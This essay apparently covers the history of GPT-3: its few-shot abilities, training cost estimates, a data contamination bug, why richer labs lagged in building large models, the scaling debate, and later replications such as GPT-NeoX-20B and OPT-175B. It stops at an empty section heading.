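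The word puzzles are better evidence of learning from examples. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Its accuracy rose from 8% with an instruction alone to 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred, although only the prompt had changed.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch or recognises one it met during training, and suspected that the answer varies by task. It must have learned French from its training text, but it may have learned the symbol puzzle on the spot. Li favoured the view that examples act as a filter, helping the model find relevant patterns it has already stored. Either way, users could now get a new task done by typing a few examples, when previously they had needed a dataset and another round of training.

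### Where it failed

GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, scoring 49.4% on a yes-or-no test. It was also poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the hardest round of one such test it scored 40%, where guessing gives 33% and the best system had reached 48%. It almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly. The team also noticed that it struggled with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

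"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that GPT-3's design might partly explain its weakness at comparing two passages. GPT-3 reads from left to right, and comparing passages may require looking back and forth between them, as BERT can. If so, OpenAI's decision to keep an old method made GPT-3 worse at these tasks, and a larger model was an expensive way to make up for it.

The GPT-3 researchers were less committed to pure scaling than their reputation suggests. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" said that scaling up text prediction alone was likely to reach its limits and would probably need to be combined with other approaches. It suggested, among other things, learning goals from human judgments, further training by reinforcement learning, and adding images.

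### What the loss curve could not predict

GPT-3's loss came out almost where the scaling laws had put it. The power law continued for another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight bend at the end. The abilities did not follow any such line. The next table compares the loss that Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts from model size alone with three of the few-shot scores that OpenAI measured:

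| Parameters | Predicted loss, in nats | Two-digit addition | Symbol puzzle | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.33 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 2.21 | 8.9% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.06 | 11.9% | 11.0% | 79.1% |
| 13 billion | 1.96 | 55.5% | 27.3% | 81.3% |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 100% | 67.2% | 86.4% |

Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the predicted loss falls by 5%, while the score for addition rises from 12% to 56%. The big jump in the LAMBADA score comes earlier, between 1.3 and 2.7 billion. The loss shows no sudden change at either point. Sums make up a tiny part of the training text, so a model could go from failing at addition to doing it perfectly without any visible effect on its average loss.

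The jump was sudden partly because the team counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right about 12% of the time. At 80% per digit, it will get the whole answer right about 51% of the time. The underlying skill may therefore have improved more smoothly than the table suggests. Even so, no one could have forecast the improvement from the loss, which contains no information about digits.

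Brown and colleagues at OpenAI credit Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in a prompt. They set out to test whether this ability would grow with scale, which they thought plausible because the loss was falling so steadily. That expectation was much less specific than a forecast that a model would learn to add.

People outside OpenAI expected less from scaling. Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, other researchers noted that Microsoft had doubled the size of the largest model and gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Even Branwen, who favoured scaling, had thought the curves were starting to bend and that it might be hard to justify going much beyond 100 billion parameters. Branwen also found nothing in GPT-3's scores on the standard language tests to suggest what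 the model could do in practice.

GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from its prompt is the strongest evidence that it contained something new. A rival could have read every paper on Transformers and scaling laws in 2019 without learning that a next-word predictor of this size would do this, because somebody had to build one to find out. On the widest definition of invention, which includes such discoveries, the methods claim fails here. Everyone who came afterwards also knew what their money would buy.

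### The price of the final run

Brown and colleagues give the training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, but no price. The best-known figure, $4.6 million, is Li's estimate, made from outside OpenAI. Li assumed that each V100 performs 28 × 10^12 operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour:

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (28 × 10^12) = 1.12 × 10^10 seconds, or about 355 years on one GPU

355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.7 million

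Li rounds this down to $4.6 million. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed. By Li's figures, a V100's special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers can in theory reach 112 × 10^12 operations a second, four times the speed in the calculation. No real training run gets close to that, but at half that speed the run would have cost $2.3 million. Li also used the lowest hourly price he could find, which required a three-year commitment. OpenAI was not an ordinary customer. The figure is best read as a few million dollars.

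GPT-3 took about 165 times as much compute as the outside estimate for GPT-2. That ratio is consistent with OpenAI's own figures of several thousand petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 and tens for GPT-2.

This amount was not unprecedented for Google and DeepMind. GPT-3 needed about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Google's largest language model of 2019, T5, used 382 petaflop/s-days by Brown and colleagues' count, or around $500,000 at Li's price. Alphabet, which owns both laboratories, reported about $26 billion of research and development spending for 2019, or $4.7 million about every hour and a half. GPT-3's final training run would have cost about 2% of what Karpathy thought DeepMind spent in 2016. Google could have paid for GPT-3, so money alone does not explain why it had no equivalent.

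### The rest of the bill

The final run was only part of the cost. OpenAI also trained the seven smaller models, which together took 515 petaflop/s-days and would add about $660,000 at the same price. It has not published how many trial runs failed or how much it paid its staff, so any total is guesswork. If failed and experimental runs used between half and twice as much compute as the final one, and the 31 authors each cost $300,000 to $500,000 for a year's work, the project would have cost roughly $17 million to $30 million, with salaries as the largest item. Some authors surely worked on it for less than a year, and staff who are not listed as authors also helped.

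The hardware was a much larger commitment. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built one of the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers in the world, "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". The machine had 10,000 V100 GPUs, according to company disclosures collected in Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*. Lockwood also quotes Microsoft's Kevin Scott, who said in 2024 that GPT-3 was trained on it. Scott dated the machine to 2020, while another Microsoft executive dated it to 2019. Brown and colleagues say only that they used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

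At Li's assumed speed, all 10,000 GPUs working together would have trained GPT-3 in 13 days, and 1,000 of them would have taken more than four months. Microsoft didn't disclose how much of its $1 billion investment went into the machine, but at Li's rental price, 10,000 V100s would have cost $131 million for a year. That is 28 times as much as the final run cost and about as much as OpenAI's nonprofit ever received in donations.

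Ordinary rented GPUs would not have been enough either. Training a single model across hundreds of machines requires very fast connections between them, because the GPUs exchange results at every step. Microsoft had been building clusters of this kind for its own language models as well as for OpenAI's. The $4.6 million estimate therefore holds only if someone else has already built such a cluster and will rent it out for a few months. Google already had its own clusters, but OpenAI had needed to change its corporate form and find a partner with a cloud business to get one.

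### The bug that stayed in

GPT-3 was trained on so much text from the internet that its training data might have included answers to the tests used to evaluate it. To prevent this, the team searched the training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in one of the tests, and planned to delete each match along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter miss matches in long documents such as books. The team noticed only after they had trained the model, and they wrote that "due to the cost of training" it was not feasible to retrain it.

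Instead, they measured how much the overlap affected the scores. For each test, they set aside every question that overlapped with the training text and scored the model on the rest. A quarter of the tests had possible overlaps in more than half of their questions, but the scores mostly stayed the same. In many cases, the training text contained the passage that a question was about but not the question or its answer. The exceptions included a test of physical common sense, where the score fell by 3 points, and a set of 273 puzzles about pronouns, of which 132 appeared in the training text. The team marked both results with an asterisk. They also had to drop several language-modelling tests they had used for GPT-2, because almost all of the material was in GPT-3's training text.

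At Li's price, a second run would have cost about half of one per cent of Microsoft's investment, so OpenAI could have afforded one. Retraining was impractical probably because it would have occupied the machine for weeks or months and delayed whatever came next.

Researchers who work with small models can fix a mistake and start again the same afternoon. At GPT-3's scale, a mistake in preparing the data was permanent, so having people who made few mistakes mattered a great deal. OpenAI also had only one model of this size, so it couldn't check how much the scores would vary between training runs of the same network. It had to choose the learning rate, the mixture of text and the pattern of attention based on what had worked in much smaller models.

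## Why richer laboratories did not build GPT-3 first

Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook could all afford a training run of a few million dollars in 2020, and all four employed people who knew how to train large language models. Yet eleven months passed before anyone else announced a model of GPT-3's size. The best-known explanation is that these companies lacked conviction, and Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the purest version of it.

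### Two scaling hypotheses

Branwen distinguishes two views of how far size can take AI. The *weak scaling hypothesis*, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must find the right algorithms one by one, roughly reproducing the parts of a mammal's brain, and then scale each one up. Compute matters mainly because it speeds up the search. The *strong scaling hypothesis* is that researchers need only one architecture that can keep growing. As they train larger versions on varied data, sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all of it.

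The case for the strong version rests on what it takes to predict text well. Branwen gives rough figures for the loss per character. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. A network that has learned which letters are common gets down to about 5, and one that has learned English words gets to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits. The remaining gap consists of rare mistakes about things like whether a character is dead or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. A network that closed the gap would have to get all of these right, and Branwen asks how anyone could then deny that it understood the text.

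Memorising can substitute for understanding only for a while. A small network can memorise many sums more easily than it can learn to add. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough training, a network that has learned to add predicts better.

Branwen had known this argument for years and found it "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. It shows that a perfect predictor would need understanding, but not how large the network would have to be. The network might also have needed more text than exists. GPT-3 convinced Branwen because it picked up new tasks at a price a company could easily afford.

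Branwen thought richer laboratories had not built GPT-3 first because Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, was too practical to spend money on such a speculative project, and DeepMind was committed to the weak hypothesis. The evidence for this was mostly indirect. Many researchers openly scorned scaling, and by 26 October 2020, about five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced an ordinary model with more than 17 billion parameters.

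Branwen also argues that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had nothing to regret if scaling failed. This explanation has little to do with courage, since two laboratories could give scaling the same odds and still choose differently if one was already behind and had less to lose.

### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Branwen supports the case by saying that GPT-2's loss was about 3.3 and that GPT-3 "halved that loss to ~1.73". These figures don't show a halving, because GPT-2's is in bits and GPT-3's is in nats.

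The 3.3 comes from a chart by Radford and colleagues, from which Branwen read a perplexity of about ten for GPT-2. The base-two logarithm of ten is 3.32, which is a loss in bits. The 1.73 comes from the trend line in the GPT-3 paper, 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, which continues the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who measured loss in nats. In the same units, the figures are:

| | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
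| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 |

The loss therefore fell by about 25%, not 50%. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size also gives 2.30 nats for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which supports the corrected figure for GPT-2. The comparison is still rough because the two losses come from different text datasets.

Branwen calculated that 1,000 times more compute would lower the loss to 1.24, and asked what "another ~30% improvement" might bring after a 50% improvement had brought so much. With the mistake corrected, the next improvement would be slightly larger than the last one. The correction also strengthens the argument that small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability, because GPT-3's new abilities came with half the improvement that Branwen thought.

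### Could the big companies afford a hundred times more?

In July 2020, Andy Jones wrote in "Are we in an AI overhang?" that spending a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 seemed plausible. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build a far more powerful system but had not realised it. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from making money.

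Jones also thought the compute could be much cheaper. A V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and performed 30 × 10^12 operations a second without using its special multiplication circuits. Reaching one petaflop/s takes 33 of them, and spreading their price over a year gives roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A gaming card cost $1,000 and could in theory reach 125 × 10^12 operations a second, which lowers the price to about $25 per petaflop/s-day. One hundred times GPT-3's compute is 364,000 petaflop/s-days, which would cost $364 million at the V100 price and $9 million at the gaming card price.

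The lower price was unrealistic because gaming cards lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. Jones treated it as a lower bound and suspected there were other bottlenecks, since otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

In a post about GPT-3, Jones expected it to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than expected. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much by outside estimates, and OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. Jones had made a reasonable estimate of what the companies could afford, but it could not show whether or when they would spend the money.

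### What the rivals had already built

If nobody at these companies believed in larger models, we would not expect the companies to have built any. The table lists their largest models from before GPT-3, and one that Google published a month later. The compute figures for Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG come from the 6ND rule and the published length of each training run.

| Model | Laboratory | Published | Parameters | Training compute, in petaflop/s-days |
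|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | about 90 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 382 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | about 1,300 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | about 190 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,640 |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion | about 150 |

Each of these teams built a large model for a different purpose. Nvidia sells GPUs, and Megatron-LM showed how to split a Transformer across 512 of them. Microsoft used Turing-NLG to promote its new training software. Google's T5 team compared dozens of ways to pretrain a network, then trained the best design further on labelled examples of each task. GShard translated 100 languages into English. It was a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each token through only a few of its parts, so most of its 600 billion parameters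 went unused for any given token. Branwen reasonably refused to count it as a rival to GPT-3.

All of these teams believed that larger models worked better, but they lacked a reason to build a general text predictor ten times larger than anyone else's and test it on tasks it had not been trained for. Doing so required a much more specific belief than "scaling works", and in 2019 the only support for that belief was GPT-2's weak scores.

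The most revealing of these models is Meena, a small chatbot that Google trained with more than a third as much compute as GPT-3. Google trained it for 30 days on 1,024 of its TPU v3 chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed 3.3 × 10^23 operations in that time, slightly more than GPT-3's whole run. David Patterson and colleagues at Google later put the actual total at 1.12 × 10^23. Meena's small size has misled people about this. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, wrote that GPT-3 had more than 65 times Meena's parameters and more than 60 times its tokens. If both ratios applied to the training run, GPT-3 would have used about 4,000 times as much compute. Meena used far more compute than its size suggests because the team trained it on the same 40 billion words of online conversation more than a hundred times.

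Meena's compute could have trained a model of about 31 billion parameters on 610 billion tokens, at the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind recommended in 2022. DeepMind's loss formula, with either its original or its corrected constants, predicts that this model's loss would have been within about 1% of GPT-3's. Nobody knew the right ratio in January 2020, and Google would have needed to collect far more varied text. But four months before GPT-3 came out, Google had used nearly enough compute on a single language model to match it. Its managers were clearly willing to pay for a very large run, but the one they funded was for a chatbot.

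### How long the others took

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. These were the first models of at least its size from other laboratories in five countries:

| Model | Laboratory | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, China | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | 14 |
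| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, US | 530 billion | October 2021 | 16 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | 280 billion | December 2021 | 18 |

A model can match GPT-3 in size without matching it in quality. Huawei trained its largest model on about 40 billion tokens, using roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Naver's main published results came from an 82-billion-parameter version. Jurassic-1 has the best claim to be GPT-3's first equal, because AI21 trained it on about as much text and reported similar scores. AI21 was a startup with a tiny fraction of Google's money, so a lack of funds is an even less likely reason for Google's delay.

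Announcement dates also exaggerate the delay. DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, then waited a year to publish it. It therefore had a model bigger than GPT-3 about seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. OpenAI must also have finished training GPT-3 some time before publishing, so the gap between the two training runs was a little longer. When Branwen observed in late October 2020 that nobody had come close to GPT-3, DeepMind was probably only weeks away from starting to train a larger model.

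Branwen asked at the time whether something like a GPT-4 was already "brewing away" inside DeepMind or Google, and thought not. Outsiders could not have known, which is a good reason to distrust any theory of a company's beliefs that rests on what it had published.

### DeepMind's bet on algorithms

DeepMind's actions fit the explanation that it held back because it expected to need new algorithms. Before GPT-3, it put large amounts of compute into other approaches, which it applied to Go and the video game StarCraft II. It then changed course quickly and started training Gopher within about six months of seeing OpenAI's results.

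Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2024 that five years earlier he would have expected abstract concepts to require another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works. He had since seen large models learn such concepts without one. That earlier view is close to Branwen's weak scaling hypothesis, and his account is the strongest support for the belief claim from any of the rivals. Hassabis was speaking long after the event, but he had no obvious reason to say he had been wrong if he hadn't been.

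DeepMind had a theory, acted on it and revised it when the evidence changed. The same theory led it to AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein structure astonished biologists in the same month that Gopher's training began. This record doesn't suggest a lack of courage, and Branwen's description of the rivals as too "hidebound" to admit a mistake fits DeepMind badly.

### Too many teams for Google's chips

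David Luan was roughly the 30th person to join OpenAI, and later led Google's work on large language models and co-led Google Brain. According to Summify's summary of *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, he blamed Google's failure on the way it allocated computing power. Researchers received credits in an internal "Brain Credit Marketplace" and used them to bid for chips. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their own work for it. OpenAI was small enough to choose one project and put most of its compute behind it.

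On this account, Google should have produced many good medium-sized models and few huge ones until somebody senior stepped in. That fits 2019 to 2021 fairly well, when different teams at Google published T5, Meena, GShard and several other large models with different designs and purposes. Google then trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 chips, and the PaLM paper had 67 authors.

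One team at Google did get 1,024 chips for a month, and used them to train Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. The marketplace can explain why large runs were difficult to arrange at Google, but not why this team chose to train a model of that kind and size.

Luan's account also doesn't rule out a lack of belief among Google's leaders, who could have overruled the marketplace whenever they thought one project mattered enough. Noam Shazeer, who had worked on the Transformer and Meena, tried to convince them. Patel and Nishball describe an internal memo, "Meena Eats the World", in which he predicted that language models would spread through daily life and come to use most of the world's computing power. They write that decision-makers mostly ignored it and that some laughed.

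This is the closest thing in the record to a proposal that managers rejected because they did not believe in scaling. It is not proof, because Patel and Nishball wrote three years later and do not give the managers' reasons. But it shows that the doubters were Google's managers. The company employed one of the strongest believers in language models, and he could not get it to act. Executives at Microsoft also had doubts about OpenAI, but the chief executive and chief technology officer eventually agreed to back it, and they had the power to do so.

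### Afraid to release it

Google also had more to lose from a badly behaved chatbot than OpenAI did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had repeatedly refused to let Meena's creators release a public demonstration, citing the company's standards on safety and fairness. Chatbots were a commercial worry too, because Google earned its money from advertisements beside search results and nobody knew how to make chatbot conversations nearly as profitable.

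A company this cautious would train large models and keep them to itself. DeepMind's decision to hold Gopher back for a year is consistent with that. So is Google's handling of LaMDA, Meena's successor, which it demonstrated in May 2021 but did not describe in detail until January 2022. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, but Google used about 13% more compute to train it.

Caution explains part of the apparent delay, but it doesn't explain well why Google had no GPT-3 in 2019, because a research model does not have to become a product. OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 too, selling access without releasing the parameters. Caution could still have had an indirect effect, since managers have less reason to pay for a model they will never let anyone use.

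### Was it coming anyway?

Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 as the next step in a series. They listed earlier language models, which had grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters in about two years, and noted that each increase had improved the results. If that growth would have continued without OpenAI, the company's conviction only made GPT-3 arrive sooner.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI was between nine and seventeen months ahead of the trend in model size. The largest model grew about 11-fold between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Turing-NLG a year later. Another year at that pace would have produced a model of about 190 billion parameters in February 2021, nine months after GPT-3. OpenAI's rivals were moving more slowly. Their largest model grew from 8.3 billion to 17 billion parameters in six months, and at that pace would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around October 2021,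 seventeen months after GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia announced their 530-billion-parameter model that same month.

This estimate is shaky for two reasons. Everyone who trained a model after May 2020 knew about GPT-3, so we can't infer from the dates of those models what would have happened without it. Also, models keep getting larger only if somebody decides to pay for each new one. Nvidia and Microsoft had both used their models to demonstrate tools for training large networks, and neither needed a model ten times larger to do that.

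The trend does explain why other laboratories had needed little conviction. A team at Google or Nvidia could double the size of the last model, report a better score and stop there. OpenAI made a jump of more than three doublings at once, while some researchers were arguing that the latest doubling had brought very little improvement. That took stronger conviction, or at least a much greater willingness to risk wasting a few million dollars.

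Karpathy has said that around 2011 he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field was short of ideas. When he read the GPT-3 paper, he realised that this had changed and that better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity". He had already suspected in early 2018 that computing power might be enough for AGI. If he still needed the paper to be convinced, people who had started out more doubtful were not especially timid to hesitate.

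### The case for being disappointed

Branwen accuses most experts of defending the status quo and refusing to make checkable predictions. The sceptical pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist deserves to be taken more seriously. When nostalgebraist wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), they had used every new model since GPT-2 and run a blog on which one of those models had written 80,138 posts.

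The blogger disagreed with Branwen about less than the title suggests. The blogger accepted that loss would keep falling as models grew, that it might fall to its theoretical limit, and that a perfect predictor would have most human abilities. The open question was whether models would become cleverer at a scale anyone could afford. If the interesting abilities emerged only with the last small reductions in loss, reaching them might take impossibly large models.

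Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was already much cleverer than GPT-2, but nost thought its few-shot scores were poor evidence for this. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-large did after ordinary training, though GPT-3 had around 500 times as many parameters. Either GPT-3 knew much more than it showed when prompted, or most of its extra parameters had added very little, and no amount of prompting could show which.

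To respond well to a prompt, a model must guess what the user wants and then do it, and larger models are better at both. Janus, another pseudonymous researcher, had found that translation illustrated the difference between these skills. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-3 often produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of translating. When it did translate, it seemed to do about as well as it did with examples. The examples had apparently only made clear that it should translate, without teaching it any French.

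The same problem can make gradual progress look sudden. OpenAI researchers had reported that small models answered George Washington when asked for either the first or the second president, and that only models with around three billion parameters got the order right. To check this, the blogger gave the GPT-2 models a chronological list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at how highly they ranked each correct name before it appeared. The small models often had the right name among their top ten guesses. A test that counted only the top answer would miss this partial knowledge of the order.

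janus replied with the best counterargument. As with GPT-3's sums, where one wrong digit spoils the answer, a single bad step can ruin a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

On this view, both sides were right about GPT-3, because its underlying skills had grown gradually but it could suddenly do things its predecessors could not.

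The essay's author added several corrections before it came out in November 2021. One was that a new training method let GPT-style models match BERT models of similar size on a standard set of tests, so there was now a way to find out what GPT-style models knew. Another was that some abilities did jump at around 100 billion parameters in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

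### How the forecasts turned out

The sceptic predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work and make fewer absurd mistakes, such as killing Dumbledore in a plot summary and then having him appear alive in hospital. They would also produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but it would lead to little.

The first part has held up well, but the last part has proved badly wrong. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

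Nost had nevertheless seen what GPT-3 was missing. In a reply to janus, nost described human reasoning as a game between a "babbler" that produces ideas and a critic that rejects most of them. GPT-3 could not take back a bad sentence once it had written it. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length, detect their own mistakes and start again. Nost had doubted that a Transformer would learn to do this by itself and expected the critic to be a separate program. One network learned both roles, but this required a new kind of training as well as a larger model.

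Gwern Branwen's forecasting record is also mixed. In 2020, Branwen thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many laboratories' research philosophies, let alone start an arms race. But DeepMind changed course within months. By May 2022, when Branwen published *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and both DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. People who had called the idea absurd now called it obvious. In October 2025, Branwen added the note "Roughly, yes" beside the original essay's question about an arms race.

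The 2022 follow-up contains more specific forecasts, and Branwen has since marked some as right or wrong. Branwen expected PaLM to remain the largest ordinary, non-mixture model, because DeepMind had just shown that developers were making models too big for their training data. That has largely held among models whose size is public. Branwen also correctly suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement. The suggestion that Chinese AI was probably overrated looked wrong by early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models. Branwen's prediction that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images remains unproven.

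Branwen expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and thought startups would build the striking applications. Branwen calls this "the most important wrong prediction". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Branwen says nobody, inside OpenAI or out, foresaw how popular a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would be. Google then dropped much of its caution, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put the combined laboratory to work on Gemini, its answer to ChatGPT.

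In 2020 Branwen wrote that OpenAI's competitors would not try to overtake it "until it's too late". Google did start late, but its Gemini models are now among the best.

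## Copying GPT-3 once it was known to work

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper showing what a model of GPT-3's size could do, so copying GPT-3 took much less conviction than building it. If GPT-3 had required only conviction and money, groups with both should have matched it quickly.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the one secret about the atomic bomb the United States might usefully have kept was that it could be built at all. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to language models in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. They wrote that the most important piece of knowledge was that scaling "was possible in the first place", and that the details mattered much less because so many groups had since worked them out. They were defending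 their decision to release a large model, so it suited them to think that the details revealed little.

A public success also helps employees who already favour an approach to win support for it inside their company. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon began scaling up language models there. He told Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

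Three groups tried to build a large model that other researchers could download and study:

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | EleutherAI, a volunteer group | Meta AI | BigScience, a research collaboration |
| Announced | February 2022 | May 2022 | July 2022 |
| Months after GPT-3 | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| Parameters | 20 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Tokens seen in training | 472 billion | 300 billion | 366 billion |
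| Compute, compared with GPT-3 | 18% | 100% | 123% |
| Hardware | 96 A100 GPUs | 992 A100 GPUs | 384 A100 GPUs |
| Length of final run | 76 days | 56 to 63 days | about 3.5 months |
| Cost | donated, worth about $770,000 | about $1.7 million for the final run | public grant worth about $3.4 million |

The compute figures come from the 6ND rule. The A100 is the Nvidia chip that followed the V100 used for GPT-3.

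### EleutherAI's volunteers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who had plenty of conviction but almost no money. Its founders included Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student in Munich. Sid Black, the main developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group's original goal was to replicate GPT-3.

In 2021 they released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, using chips that Google lent them for free. The cloud company CoreWeave donated its GPUs for the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. The final training run took 1,830 hours, and testing took the equivalent of another 920. At Google's list price of about $2.90 an hour for each A100 GPU, the run and testing would have cost a paying customer around $770,000.

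EleutherAI tested its models and OpenAI's with the same software, without giving any of them examples:

| Test | GPT-J, 6 billion | GPT-3, about 6.7 billion | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 68.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag, most sensible ending | 51.8% | 50.5% | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| ARC Challenge, school science | 34.0% | 33.4% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
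| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 17.0% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 40.9% |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8% | 2.5% | 57.0% | 76.9% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.6% | 0.4% | 34.4% | 48.3% |

(OpenAI's own zero-shot score for GPT-3 on TriviaQA was 64.3%, so these numbers are useful only for comparing models within the table.)

GPT-J was about as good as OpenAI's model of similar size, and much better at arithmetic. Black and colleagues attributed that advantage to the amount of mathematics in the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of text from 22 sources that EleutherAI's volunteers had assembled. AI21 Labs, a company funded by investors, also relied on the Pile to train Jurassic-1.

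GPT-NeoX-20B fell short of the full GPT-3 on every test in the table, by a little on predicting text and by a lot on recalling facts. The corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula gives a loss of 2.06 nats for GPT-NeoX-20B and 2.01 for GPT-3, a difference of about 2%. This is another case of a small difference in loss accompanying a large difference in ability, although the two models were trained on different text.

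Much of the design came from published work. The volunteers built on training software from Nvidia and Microsoft. Trying out different settings at full size was impractical, so they chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for its 13- and 175-billion-parameter models. The main text of their paper gives this value as ten times too small, but the list of settings at the back is correct. They also made a coding mistake that gave each layer two separate normalization steps instead of a shared one. They noticed it too late to start again, as OpenAI had with the bug in GPT-3's data filter, but small tests suggested that it did no harm.

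EleutherAI's volunteers stopped at 20 billion parameters mainly because of hardware. At the speed they reached, their 96 GPUs would have taken about 14 months to do as much computation as GPT-3's training. The shortage of GPUs also slowed their tests. They could not afford to test GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, because OpenAI charged for every query.

### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta had the money and set out to copy GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with the same number of layers, width and number of training tokens as GPT-3. Ten of the paper's 19 authors trained and monitored the largest model. Meta had already trained ordinary models of up to 13 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion.

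Meta's text collection had only 180 billion tokens, so training went through it more than once. The collection combined parts of the Pile with news, books and Reddit conversations. The team left out other parts of the Pile because they made training a model with 1.3 billion parameters less stable.

On 16 standard tests with no examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, scores for both families of models varied erratically with model size. With one or more examples in the prompt, OPT's average fell behind GPT-3's, so the copy was weakest at the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable. Zhang and colleagues suspected that they had run these tests differently from OpenAI, which would explain part of the gap.

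OPT also tended to repeat itself and get stuck in loops. Cottier's study originally counted it as the first successful replication of GPT-3. After readers objected that people who used both models found OPT much worse, he wrote that he probably would not class it as a success if he were starting again.

### What the logbook recorded

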